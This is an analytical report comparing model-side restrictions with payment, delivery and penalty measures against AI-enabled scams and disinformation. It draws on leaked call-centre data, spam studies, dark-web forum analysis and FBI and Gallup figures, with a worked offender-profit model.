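# Supply-side and demand-side interventions against AI-enabled fraud and abuse

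## What are supply-side and demand-side interventions?

AI-enabled fraud and abuse is the use of generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request) to deceive for gain. It includes scams, spam, fake reviews and disinformation. These all predate generative AI, but it can make the deceptive material cheaper to produce and harder to recognise.

A supply-side intervention restricts the ability to generate deceptive content. For example, an AI company can train its model to refuse certain requests, ban accounts, or limit who may use a tool. A demand-side intervention lowers what an offender can expect to gain and keep, even if they can still make the content. Banks can block payments, advertising networks can withhold revenue, and legislators can raise penalties. Which approach suits an offence depends a good deal on how the offence works.

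### An investment scam, step by step

Mark (a pseudonym) hoped to turn an inheritance into a deposit on a house. He saw promotions for an investment scheme in his Google News feed and watched a video of the British television presenter Ben Fogle trading. The video was apparently a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person. Mark signed up with a platform called FX Admirals and lost at least £25,000, as Stocks, Mannering and colleagues reported in *Celebrities Voice Anger And Frustration Over Online Scam Ads That Target Fans* (2025). His calls with the scammers later turned up in a leak to Swedish Television, which is why outsiders know so much about the business. The leak covered two groups of call centres that took at least $275 million from at least 32,000 people.

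Once the content was made, someone had to get it in front of people. In this trade, that is usually done by affiliate marketers, who earn a fee for each customer they bring in. They run targeted advertisements on social media and pass on the details of anyone who fills in the form. The targeting also hides the ads from everyone else. For example, Fogle hired a legal team to find the ads that used his face, but the team could not find them.

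The fees are surprisingly high. Qurium (2025), a Swedish digital-forensics group, went through the accounts of the larger of the two operations, which reporters named the Sapphire Network. It paid affiliates roughly $1,000 for each person who made a first deposit, and $1,350 for a Canadian. The first deposit was only $250, so the network started each new relationship about $750 down. It could afford to. Qurium puts its total takings for 2021 to 2024 at $247 million from 27,000 people, or about $9,000 each. (Mark's platform may have paid different rates.)

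Qurium's *The Milking* describes a "conversion agent" who phones people within a day of registration, often within minutes. The agent follows a script, asks about age and salary, and talks the person through depositing the first $250. About one registrant in fourteen pays it. A second agent takes over the next day and may stay in touch for six months or more, always with a reason to deposit more. New agents have a senior colleague on the line, the "whisperer", who dictates their replies word by word. Agents also send victims fake passports to win their trust, and some of the photographs in them come from AI tools. Otherwise, human staff handled the conversations with victims.

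This is an authorised payment scam, a fraud that tricks the victim into making the transfer. Qurium found that a first attempt to pay by bank card often failed, and that victims then entered their card details on a payment page the scammers had set up. Victims got back only 2% of what they deposited.

The last step is cash-out, in which the offender turns a victim's payment into money they can safely spend. amaBhungane, a South African investigative newsroom, followed this step through the syndicate's South African platforms, which were separate from Mark's. Across all its brands, the syndicate seems to have used more than 200 payment methods, many of them obscure and short-lived. The leak also contains about 77,000 cryptocurrency wallet addresses.

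Measures of both kinds can act along this chain, though not evenly.

| Step | Supply-side measures | Demand-side measures |
|---|---|---|
| Making the content | Refusals, account bans, limits on tools that imitate real people | Penalties for impersonation |
| Obtaining accounts or ads | | Checks on who is buying the advertisement |
| Reaching targets | Refusal to write or translate the messages | Ad removal, spam filters, call blocking |
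| Conversation | Refusals and bans, if the offender uses a model to talk | Blocking of phone numbers and chat accounts |
| Payment | Refusal to draw fake receipts or trading screens | Payment delays, warnings and blocks |
| Cash-out | | Account closures, seizures, money-laundering prosecutions |

A scam is pointless unless the scammer can cash out, but a developer of AI models has nothing to refuse at that step. Research on misuse tends to leave it out. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) divides the offence into planning, intelligence gathering, falsification, engagement and execution, evasion, and scaling, with no separate stage for moving the money. That division is reasonable for listing what a language model might help with, but it would be a poor guide to where to stop a scam.

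Other scams rely on AI for much more of the chain than Mark's did. In one that began in October 2025, text messages drew people into WhatsApp groups of around 90 members, where "experts" and fellow investors celebrated invented profits for weeks before anyone asked for a deposit. The security company Check Point concluded that nearly all the members were fake and that language models wrote much of the talk. It inferred the use of language models from the pattern of the messages, and it sells protection against apps used in this kind of scam. A Cambodian network that used ChatGPT is better documented, because OpenAI could see the accounts. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), the network's members used the model to build dating personas, translate messages to targets, and produce images of passports, stock-purchase confirmations and a cryptocurrency trading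 screen. In both cases the victim still had to send money.

### Where the border blurs

Delivery controls are checks on the channels that carry content to its targets. Examples include spam filters, phone companies blocking suspicious calls, and social networks asking advertisers for proof of identity. These controls don't restrict AI models or involve banks, but this report counts them as demand-side because a message that never arrives earns nothing, and the sender can still produce more.

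A model's refusal leaves an offender needing another way to produce the text, while a filter leaves them needing another way to deliver it, and the two problems take different amounts of effort and expense to solve. One could still draw the line between supply-side and demand-side interventions elsewhere, because it makes little difference to the person who never sees a message whether a model refused to write it or a mail server discarded it.

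The kind of company involved also does not determine whether an intervention is supply-side or demand-side, because one company can contribute to both. OpenAI's bans on the Cambodian accounts were supply-side. But the investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp, and OpenAI afterwards passed signals about the network to other companies and the authorities, who could use them to block messages or make arrests.

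Email spam is a useful precedent. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How to Regulate Deepfake Financial Fraud*, Alice Marwick, director of research at the institute Data & Society, credits the decline of spam to better filters, users who learned to recognise it, and a US law that penalised spammers. None of these limited anyone's ability to write spam. Marwick was summarising from memory and did not measure how much each one contributed.

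### Whose demand?

Writers on misinformation often use the same two labels differently. In 2017, Anya Schiffrin, who teaches technology policy at Columbia University, proposed dividing fixes for false information online into supply-side and demand-side solutions. She later explained in an opinion piece for the news site Context that demand-side fixes concern the responsibility of audiences, while supply-side fixes concern the supply of false material. Her supply-side fixes included using AI to screen posts and to remove them or rank them lower.

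Under the definitions above, that screening is a delivery control and therefore demand-side. Two writers can thus classify the same filter differently while agreeing on what it does. Schiffrin's first reason for doubting that screening would be enough was that the financial incentives to produce or circulate false information were too great. From here on, "demand" means the offender's motive, including such incentives, and "audience demand" means people's appetite for false or partisan content.

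Supply and demand can move together. Someone who learns to spot a fake investment advertisement becomes a less promising target for scammers. But demand can also persist without paid supply, most obviously in politics, where many people want partisan stories and would look for them even if nobody were paid to write them.

### What the offender is paid in

A demand-side measure has to take away whatever the offender is after, and there are four main possibilities.

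The first is victims' money. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) reports that investment fraud was the costliest type reported to it in 2025, at $8.6 billion. About $632 million of that came from complaints that mentioned AI, according to PPC Land. IC3 counts a case as AI-related only if the person complaining says so, and a victim of a good deepfake may not know AI was used.

A seller who posts or buys fake reviews profits from the extra sales they bring. Because these are ordinary purchases of a real product, the buyer's bank sees nothing suspicious. The marketplace is mainly responsible for making the reviews worthless, by deleting them or ignoring them in its rankings.

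Mass-produced websites, videos and songs earn advertising or royalty income even if nobody in the audience pays or is deceived. The money comes from an advertising network or a streaming service, which can decline to pay.

The last payoff is political effect, and an offender who seeks it may not be trying to make money. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one AI model, and notes that operators typically combine such models with websites and social media accounts. If a government covers the costs, there is no victim's payment to block or revenue to withhold, but delivery controls still apply.

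These businesses share suppliers. Qurium accused three affiliate marketing companies of helping to spread disinformation while also advertising scams, which the companies denied. A year later, Qurium published its findings from the leaked files, in which all three companies appear as suppliers to the call centres. A measure against one such company could therefore affect both scams and disinformation.

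### Uplift, choke points, displacement and open-weight models

Uplift is how much more an offender achieves with an AI tool than with the alternatives already available. One worker in a scam compound, quoted in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), speaks no English and relies on ChatGPT, explaining that "the AI tool is much better than google translate". The uplift here is the difference between ChatGPT and Google Translate, because the compound would have used Google Translate otherwise. Supply-side measures can take away only the uplift. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found repeatedly that the people the company banned had added AI to existing ways of working, which suggests they could fall back on those methods.

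A choke point is a step in an illegal business that depends on a few providers who are hard to replace. The leaked call centres placed millions of calls a year through only five internet-telephone companies, but nobody has shown that those companies would have been hard to replace. Payment looks more like a choke point. SkyMT, one of the South African platforms, lost its payment provider in late 2023 after fraud complaints, then used the bank accounts of a scrap-metal company until at least two banks closed them. It collapsed at the end of the year, and amaBhungane judged that this was "very possibly" because it had no way to take deposits.

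What happened next illustrates displacement, the movement of offending to another place, method or target after an intervention. A sister platform, Finbok, had lost the same provider but switched to others. Finbok and one other brand together took in just over $12 million in 2024. Cutting off payment may therefore have shut down one brand without stopping the syndicate.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run without its developer monitoring them. WPTV reports that some of the accounts OpenAI caught in 2025 used ChatGPT to adjust a phishing system that was ultimately meant to run on DeepSeek, a Chinese family of open-weight models. OpenAI could ban those accounts, but nobody can cut off a scammer's access to a model already downloaded to their own computer.

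### What counts as success

A measure succeeds if it leaves less harm than there would have been without it. For fraud, harm mostly means money lost, though Data & Society also counts damage to public trust and to the reputations of the people impersonated. Companies and police tend to publish counts of bans, takedowns, arrests and seizures instead of measures of harm. Such actions are easy to count because the organisation took them itself.

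The gap can be very wide. OpenAI banned the Cambodian network's accounts but says the full scale of the losses is unknown. In March 2026 Meta announced that it had disabled more than 150,000 accounts linked to scam centres in Southeast Asia, in an operation that also led to 21 arrests. Hendrix found it hard to tell whether this would make much difference to a problem of that size. Facebook took down the fake articles about Fogle after his lawyers wrote, but they soon reappeared. In October and November 2025, European police broke up a cryptocurrency fraud network that had processed more than €700 million, targeting its call centres, its laundering accounts and the advertisers behind its deepfake campaigns. The seizures that Riehle (2025) lists in *Cryptocurrency Fraud Infrastructure Dismantled* come to about €1.2 million, less than 0.2% of that sum. The operation may well have prevented large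 future losses, but neither figure measures them.

A drop in one model's deceptive outputs is also a poor measure, because scammers may switch to another model and victims would lose as much as before. The measure has to include harm that moved elsewhere. It should also include harm to honest users, since OpenAI has seen many people ask its models for help identifying scams, and a model that refused to discuss fraud couldn't help them.

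Even reported losses can mislead, because they rise when more people complain and fall when victims are too ashamed to come forward. The best evidence comes from comparing the change in losses after a measure is adopted with the change somewhere that did not adopt it, and checking whether other kinds of fraud grew in the meantime.

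## When does cheaper content lead to more harm?

Writing the message is only one of an offender's costs, and often a small one. Cheaper text therefore helps some offenders much more than others. A formula for the offender's profit makes it possible to see which ones:

profit = N·d·r·q·V·k − N·c − N·d·r·t − F

The first term is the money the offender keeps. The other three are the cost of sending, the cost of handling replies, and fixed costs such as software and websites. The table gives invented values for an email scam.

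| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Messages sent | 1,000,000 |
| d | Share delivered | 0.2 |
| r | Share of delivered messages that get a reply | 0.001 |
| q | Share of repliers who pay | 0.05 |
| V | Payment from each victim | $2,000 |
| k | Share the offender keeps after reversals and laundering | 0.5 |
| c | Cost per message | $0.001 |
| t | Labour per reply | $20 |
| F | Fixed costs | $1,000 |

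Of the million emails, 200,000 arrive and 200 people reply. Ten of them pay a total of $20,000, and the offender keeps half. That $10,000 covers $1,000 for sending, $4,000 for labour and $1,000 of fixed costs, leaving a profit of $4,000.

If the offender hands most of the correspondence to a language model and t falls from $20 to $2, profit rises to $7,600. Making emails free (c = 0) while human staff still answer replies would raise profit much less, to $5,000.

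Countermeasures could change both t and k. A guardrail (any safeguard in or around a model meant to stop harmful use) might force the offender to rephrase requests or switch between models, which would raise t to $6. A payment control might halve k.

| Who answers replies | Countermeasure | t | k | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human staff | None | $20 | 0.5 | $4,000 |
| Human staff | Payment control | $20 | 0.25 | −$1,000 |
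| AI | None | $2 | 0.5 | $7,600 |
| AI | Guardrail | $6 | 0.5 | $6,800 |
| AI | Payment control | $2 | 0.25 | $2,600 |
| AI | Both | $6 | 0.25 | $1,800 |

The guardrail triples the cost of each AI-run conversation but reduces the offender's profit by only $800, because these conversations cost so little to begin with. The payment control reduces profit by $5,000 whether a person or an AI answers the emails, which makes the human-staffed scam unprofitable but not the AI-run one. Switching from human staff to AI lowers the break-even value of k from 0.30 to 0.12, so a payment control has to deprive the offender of 88% of the takings instead of 70%.

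In general, a measure is most effective at the step the offender can't cheaply expand or replace. Because AI makes conversation plentiful, payment is the more promising place to act, but payment controls also have to be stricter to work. A guardrail can slightly reduce how strict they need to be. With t at $6, the break-even k is 0.16 instead of 0.12.

Victims lose the same $20,000 in every row of the table, however much the offender makes. Harm grows when higher profits attract competitors or lead offenders to send more messages or choose different targets, and it disappears if the scam is no longer worth running. Some measures also protect people directly. For example, a spam filter that halves d saves five people from paying and cuts the AI-run scam's profit to $2,800. But the offender can undo this by sending twice as many emails, which costs only another $1,000.

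The real value of k is probably high in many scams. Victims of the leaked call centres got back only 2% of their deposits. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) cites a US Senate investigation which found that the three largest banks behind the payment service Zelle reimbursed victims of authorised payment scams only 12% of the time in 2023. A reimbursement doesn't lower k if the bank pays it from its own funds and the scammer keeps the money. Launderers' fees lower k without helping the victim.

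### A business that depended on cheap sending

Spam is the best-measured case. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent junk email. They changed the links in some of the emails to lead to a copy of the spammers' online pharmacy, which recorded which visitors reached the purchase page but took no payment details.

Over 26 days, the altered campaign targeted about 347.6 million addresses. Receiving mail servers accepted an estimated 23.8% of the emails, and filters then caught many of those. At Gmail, about one test message in 15,000 reached the inbox. The links drew 10,522 visits and 28 attempted purchases worth $2,731.88 in total, or one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million emails.

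At the going rate of about $80 per million emails, sending the spam would have cost ten times what it earned. The spammer would also have had to share the revenue with the pharmacy's operators, so Kanich and colleagues calculated that hiring someone else to send it would only make sense at a twentieth of the price. They suspected that Storm's owners were running the pharmacy campaign themselves, without paying for delivery. If so, the margins may have been thin enough to leave spammers "economically susceptible to new defenses".

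Cheaper writing would have barely helped this business. Storm's software already varied the wording of each email automatically, and a website took the orders, so t was close to zero. Personalised text could have made the business unprofitable. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating a personalised phishing email at $0.002 to $0.004, or at least $2,000 per million emails. The Storm campaign could afford only about $4 per million, so personalisation would have had to bring in roughly 500 times as many buyers to pay for itself.

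Personalisation makes more sense when each victim is worth more to the scammer. In the invented scam, raising c from $0.001 to $0.003 adds $2,000 to the cost of the mailing, which about two extra victims would cover. Nobody can say in general whether personalisation would bring in those two victims. Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against applying their response rates to other campaigns, and good figures for q are rare.

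That gap can change the answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) used a similar formula to estimate what a phisher could earn. They had no reliable figure for the share of clicks that lead to money, so they used rates from legitimate marketing, which ranged from 0.6% to 7.9%. For a phisher who could otherwise earn a US wage, their estimates for fully automated phishing ranged from a loss of $11 an hour to a profit of $310 an hour. These estimates are probably too high because they leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money.

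### Why scammers sent unbelievable emails

Emails cost almost nothing to send, but each reply to a scam email starts a long correspondence that takes up the scammer's time. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argued that this is why so many scammers used to write about Nigerian princes. A more believable story would get more replies, but most of the people who replied would work out what was going on before they paid. A ridiculous story puts those people off at the start, and the few who still answer are unusually gullible and therefore worth the scammer's time.

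Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, also calculates when pursuing everyone is profitable. The share of people who will pay must be greater than C/(G + C), where C is the cost of a failed attempt and G is the net gain from a successful one. If 1% of people would pay, for example, the net gain from a success must be more than 99 times the cost of a failure.

The same condition follows from the profit formula. A failed conversation costs t, and a successful one earns V·k − t, so answering every reply is profitable if q is greater than t/(V·k). In the invented scam, that threshold is 2% with human staff and 0.2% with AI.

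This changes which email makes the scammer more money. Suppose a more believable version gets 1,000 replies instead of 200, and 15 people pay instead of 10. With human staff, the 800 extra conversations cost $16,000 and bring in only $5,000, so the $4,000 profit becomes a $7,000 loss. With AI, the believable email makes $11,000, compared with $7,600 for the ridiculous one. The number of victims rises by half from the same number of emails.

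Guardrails look more useful in this example than they did before. The believable email earns the scammer more only while a reply costs less than $6.25. If a guardrail raised that cost, t, to $7, the scammer would earn more by going back to the ridiculous email. The scam would still be profitable, but five fewer people would lose their money.

Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that Herley offered his explanation without data on which emails succeed. It suggests that the implausible emails could come from beginners who can't afford anything better and mostly fail. Either way, a scammer who spends time or money on every conversation has a reason to avoid hopeless ones.

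### When a conversation costs a cent or two

Herley briefly covers the case where t is almost zero. When failures cost nothing, he writes, "there's little point in restraint", and the attacker may as well pursue everyone. In 2012, this was true of sending spam, but not of talking to the people who replied.

Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, predicted that language models would automate scammers' conversations with people who reply. They argued that the labour of persuading these people had limited scams, and that a subtler approach using chatbots would reach many more potential victims than "Nigerian prince" emails did.

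That prediction now looks right about cost, at least for short scams. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), ten language models played both the buyers and a seller who offered free patio furniture but asked for a delivery fee in advance. All 1,200 conversations cost about $18, or 1.5 cents each, and 61% ended in a payment. Each payment therefore cost 2.5 cents to obtain, against a fee of $35 or $70. The buyers were simulated, so the payment rate is weak evidence about real people, but the running cost would be similar.

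A human scammer would need a great many willing buyers to make a living from $35 payments, but with a model, each conversation is cheap enough to try with nearly anyone. However, Squire tested only the conversation. A real scammer would also need a marketplace listing, an account that survives moderation and a way to move the money. Cheaper chat doesn't lower the cost of any of these.

Romance scams are harder to judge because the conversations last for weeks. In one division of a scam compound in Myanmar, 87% of the roughly 300 staff worked on finding targets and building trust, according to *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. They did Herley's sorting by hand. Workers had to learn each target's job, family background and investment experience in the first few conversations, and the team then decided whether to continue. They often opened with a text that seemed meant for someone else, which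 is a good way to get replies from people who aren't gullible. Cheap labour had therefore made believable openings worthwhile before AI did.

In many compounds that labour was cheap because the workers were victims of trafficking. Insiders interviewed in late 2024 and 2025 said that it still cost less than using language models through a paid interface, and that this was the main obstacle to full automation. This is evidence against the view that lower costs alone will lead AI to transform these scams. The comparison may have changed since, as models have become cheaper and police have put more pressure on the compounds. But some of the labour is harder to replace than the rest. Senior staff take over to get the victim to invest, because a mistake at that point could waste weeks of work.

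Some evidence suggests that scams that depend on a reply became more common as chatbots spread. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), an analysis of scam messages posted on Reddit, found a sharp rise in these scams between 2022 and 2023. The analysis doesn't establish a cause. Chatbots could explain the rise, since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, but so could an expansion of the scam compounds or more people posting the messages they received.

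Cheap conversation also weakens one of the defences Herley proposed, flooding scammers with plausible targets who will never pay. This can work surprisingly well when failed attempts are expensive. In one of his examples, cutting the share of genuine prospects from 10% to 1% reduces the number of people successfully attacked by a factor of almost 24, because the scammer also has to become choosier. If each decoy costs the scammer only a cent, there is much less reason to be choosy.

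Satyam and colleagues modelled this contest with AI on both sides. In their simulation, scamming stops being profitable once decoys make up about 55–60% of the people a scammer talks to. They present this as a result of their assumptions, not a forecast. One assumption is that each turn with a decoy costs the scammer a twentieth of what a victim's payment is worth, far more than running a model would cost. With a lower cost, the threshold would probably be higher. Decoys can also help defenders find accounts to report. If a decoy gets as far as asking where to send the money, the scammer may reveal a bank account or cryptocurrency wallet. Reporting it lowers k, which matters however little the conversation cost the scammer.

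### Where the formula stops working

Some scams depend on convincing content, which the formula treats only as a cost. For example, a scammer might clone a man's voice and call his grandmother to ask for bail money. Hardly anyone would pay if the voice were unconvincing, so a restriction on voice cloning would lower q instead of raising t. In the invented AI-run scam, halving q reduces profit to $2,600, just as halving k does, but it also halves the number of victims.

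Romance scams sometimes have a step like this too. Targets may want to see the person they have been writing to, and *Love, Lies, and Language Models* found that compounds routinely use face-swapping software for brief "verification" calls. Compounds can also put a stand-in on camera, so the effect of restricting face-swapping depends on how much more it helps scammers than a stand-in would.

Offenders can also run out of new people to target. According to the formula, an offender who makes money on a million emails should send a billion, but more and more of the extra emails would go to people who had already ignored earlier ones. Storm had partly reached this point in 2008, when only 61.5% of the addresses on its pharmacy lists were unique.

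In the example, suppose each repeat mailing to the same million addresses gets half as many replies as the one before. With human staff, only the first three mailings are profitable. AI makes a fourth barely profitable, but not a fifth. Cutting the cost of conversation by 90% therefore raises the expected number of victims from 17.5 to 18.75, an increase of 7%. Even if everything were free, the total could never exceed 20.

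Competition makes saturation worse for offenders. Herley notes that rival attackers reduce each other's returns when they pursue the same people. If AI makes scamming easier to start, the new scammers may take some of their victims from existing ones, while everyone else receives more messages. Total losses would then rise proportionally less than the number of scams.

Offenders can find new groups of victims, including small groups that fixed costs used to protect. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) argues that breaking into a program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper than breaking into one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so attackers prefer popular programs. Similarly, a scam in a minority language or aimed at a single profession may not have been worth preparing by hand.

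Building an automated system has a fixed cost, which Heiding and colleagues put at $16,120 for theirs. They estimated that a phisher in a low-wage country would recover it after targeting between 2,859 and 54,123 people, depending on how many clicks lead to money. If fixed costs fall further, saturation among the usual targets will protect fewer people, because offenders can afford to move on to groups they previously ignored.

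The formula doesn't fit political operators, because for them V·k is not money. A government that pays for propaganda has a budget and wants to buy as much influence as it can. With $100,000, it can publish a million posts at 10 cents each, or ten million at 1 cent each. It has no replies to answer or payments to collect, so cheaper content directly increases the amount of propaganda, although ten times as many posts may bring much less than ten times the influence.

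## How much do offenders use generative AI, and what does it add?

Showing that a model can write a scam (plausibility) does not show that it works better than the offender's other options (performance) or that any offender uses it (observed use). These terms come from *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024).

One successful test is enough to show that offenders could plausibly use generative AI for a given crime. For scams this is more or less settled, since the models in Squire's simulation ran a fake furniture giveaway through to payment. A failed test would have been harder to interpret, because a better prompt or extra software might have made it succeed.

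Performance covers quality, reliability, cost and ease of use, compared with whatever the offender would do otherwise. Goldstein and Sastry give an example from biosecurity where researchers skipped this comparison. In 2023, students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. The exercise caught policymakers' attention, but it didn't test whether the students could have found the same information with Google. Later studies that did measure uplift had less clear results.

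Observed use covers who uses a model, for what, and how often. Testing a model before release can't show this, because analysts often guess wrong about what offenders will want. In the 1980s, US government analysts worried that publishing encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks. That didn't happen, but criminals did start using encryption to hide their activities.

Evidence on how offenders use generative AI comes from groups that each see a different part of it. AI companies see what their own customers do, researchers see what offenders write on forums, and victims see the fraud or abuse that reached them.

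### What fraudsters talk about

Dread is an English-language dark web forum that works much like Reddit. Its members discuss fraud there but buy and sell elsewhere. For *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) collected the public discussions in nine of Dread's fraud communities from February 2018 to January 2026. The collection contains 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from 50,761 accounts.

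The researchers sorted the communities into six stages of fraud, from acquiring tools to laundering the proceeds. They then searched the posts and comments for 32 AI-related expressions, including "ChatGPT", "deepfake" and the names of models marketed to criminals, such as WormGPT. Only 1,102 of them, or 0.30%, contained any of these expressions.

| Stage | What members discuss | Posts and comments | With an AI term | Share |
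|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking tools and malware | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Data acquisition | Stolen card details | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Fraud methods, refund abuse | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Forged documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Banks' security and fraud checks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction | Laundering and cash-out | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

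The hacking community produced 62% of the mentions of AI, while the execution and extraction communities together produced eight. Their small size only partly explains the low number, because they would have produced about 24 if their members had brought up AI at the average rate for everyone outside the hacking community.

AI also reached the execution and laundering stages late. The execution community first mentioned it in May 2024, and the laundering community in February 2025. Together, the nine communities mentioned AI 83 times in the nearly five years before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and 1,019 times afterwards.

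One reason for the delay may be that few people work in both execution and extraction, so a hacker who finds a good use for a language model may not know many launderers. Roughly 72% of accounts posted about only one stage. Just 259 posted about both execution and extraction, less than a third of the number Sundriyal and colleagues would have expected by chance.

By the end of the period, hackers seem to have found AI unremarkable, since their posts about it drew no more comments than their other posts. In the stolen-card communities, where the topic was rarer, a typical AI post drew eight comments, compared with four for other posts. Sundriyal and colleagues interpret the extra comments as a response to novelty.

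Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that the results count against the strongest claims that AI is opening up cybercrime to everyone. But they can't tell whether AI has little to offer in the later stages, hasn't caught on yet, or isn't something the people involved discuss semi-publicly. Launderers do talk about their work, since their posts get more replies than those in any other stage. If AI became important to running these frauds, Sundriyal and colleagues would expect to see it in the laundering community first.

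Mentions are also an imperfect measure of use. The total includes a member who complains that ChatGPT is useless but not one who uses it every day without saying so. The search would also miss someone who just recommended "using AI" for a task, because its terms don't include the word "AI" by itself.

The study's biggest limitation is probably the kind of fraud that Dread's members practise. None of the nine communities is mainly about talking to victims, and "execution" here means getting past a bank's defences rather than spending weeks persuading someone to invest. The study is therefore good evidence about stolen cards, forged documents and laundering in one English-speaking forum, but weak evidence about the scam compounds, where workers have described relying on ChatGPT.

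### What victims report

According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), 22,364 of the 1,008,597 complaints it received in 2025 (2.2%) were AI-related. They accounted for $893 million of the $20.9 billion in reported losses (4.3%).

| Type of fraud | AI-related losses | All reported losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
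| Tech support | $19 million | $2,135 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence scams | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | $13 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
| All complaints | $893 million | $20,877 million | 4.3% |

(In business email compromise, a scammer poses as a manager or supplier to get a company to transfer money.)

Investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related losses. Some better-known uses of AI make up a very small share. For example, "distress" scams, in which a caller may clone a relative's voice to fake an emergency, account for a little over $5 million.

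The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Part of the difference arises because investment fraud, which causes large losses with or without AI, accounts for 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of complaints overall. Among investment complaints, the average loss was about $145,000 for those related to AI and $118,500 overall. This gap is proportionally smaller, and it could arise because people who lose more look harder into how the fraud happened and so are more likely to notice that AI was involved.

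The FBI's label depends on what the complaint mentions, so it misses victims who never noticed the AI. It can also overcount, because someone who lost money to a fake "AI trading bot" would probably mention AI in the complaint even if no AI was involved. This matters most for investment fraud, where offenders often pretend to sell AI products.

The FBI takes the gap between $632 million and more than $8 billion in investment losses as a sign that many victims don't realise how much AI may be involved. That may be true, but the gap would look the same if most investment scammers didn't use AI.

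Gallup asked scam victims directly and found a higher figure. Its *United States of Scams* (2026) surveyed 5,173 US adults in January and February 2026, including 472 whose household had lost money to a scam in 2025. About 12% of these victims said the scam involved AI or a deepfake, more than five times the AI-related share of FBI complaints. Part of the difference is probably that Gallup asked every victim about AI, whereas a complaint counts as AI-related only if the subject comes up. The two groups of victims also differ. Gallup relied on respondents to judge whether the scammer had used AI, which it warns can be hard to detect.

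Victims' reports are likely to overrepresent deepfakes and underrepresent translation and drafting, because victims are less likely to notice those uses. A face that freezes on a video call might give the scammer away, but a fluent text message looks the same whether a language model wrote it, a person wrote it, or a person wrote it in Chinese and a model translated it. Victims also can't see whether the scammer used a model to help choose them as a target or to get advice on what to say next.

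### How much goes unreported

Most scams never appear in federal figures. In the Gallup survey, 13% of victims reported the scam to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, or to federal law enforcement, while 55% told their bank and 25% told a payment app. An AP-NORC poll also found that few victims went to the federal government or local police, according to Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026).

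*Banks see $68 billion in scam losses Washington misses* (Pape, 2026) describes banks and payment apps as the country's de facto scam-reporting system. That seems fair, although about a fifth of the victims in Gallup's survey told no organisation at all. Of those who didn't report, 75% thought reporting wouldn't help them get their money back, and 58% said not knowing where to report was a factor.

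Gallup estimates that US adults lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025, compared with $16 billion in losses reported to the FTC. Gallup's estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of $33 billion to $114 billion, because the typical victim lost $500 and the total depends heavily on a few people who lost tens of thousands. Aspen Institute's *A Pervasive Threat* (2025) cites the FTC's own estimate for all fraud, which is $196 billion a year.

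The same correction would be too big for the FBI's AI figure. If only 13% of scams reach federal agencies, dividing $893 million by 0.13 gives almost $7 billion, but people are much more likely to report large losses. Only 3% of scams under $125 reached a federal agency, compared with 20% of those that cost $2,000 or more, so the FBI already hears about a larger share of the money than of the victims. The correction would also assume that victims of AI-related scams are as likely to report as everyone else, and that they know AI was involved.

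This bias also affects which kinds of scam seem to involve AI. If scammers mainly use AI to run many small scams, like the fake delivery fees in Squire's simulation, those scams would barely show up in the FBI's figures, and a few expensive investment frauds would still dominate the totals.

### Did cybercrime jump when ChatGPT came out?

Because AI is hard to spot in individual cases, one alternative is to look for a change in the totals. *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* (Luu and Samuel, 2025) does this using two public databases, AbuseIPDB, which collects reports of internet addresses involved in hacking, spamming and other abuse, and Chainabuse, which collects reports of cryptocurrency scams. The data cover about 464 million reported addresses from January 2022 to October 2023, and 281,115 scam reports from January 2021 to October 2023.

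They used an interrupted time series, a method that fits a trend to the data before an event and checks whether the level or slope changes afterwards. Their model is:

weekly reports = a + b·(weeks since start) + c·(1 after ChatGPT's release, otherwise 0) + d·(weeks since release) + error

Here c is the size of any sudden jump, and d is the change in the weekly trend.

Reports jumped in both databases. Weekly reports of malicious addresses rose by 1.12 million (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.61 million), roughly a quarter above the level the earlier trend had reached. Weekly scam reports rose by about 722 (416 to 1,028), or roughly three-quarters. Scam reports then climbed faster than before, by about ten extra reports each week, while reports of malicious addresses levelled off.

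Random variation from week to week is unlikely to explain changes this large. But the method can't show by itself that ChatGPT caused them, because it attributes any change around 30 November 2022 to the release, including changes that would have happened anyway.

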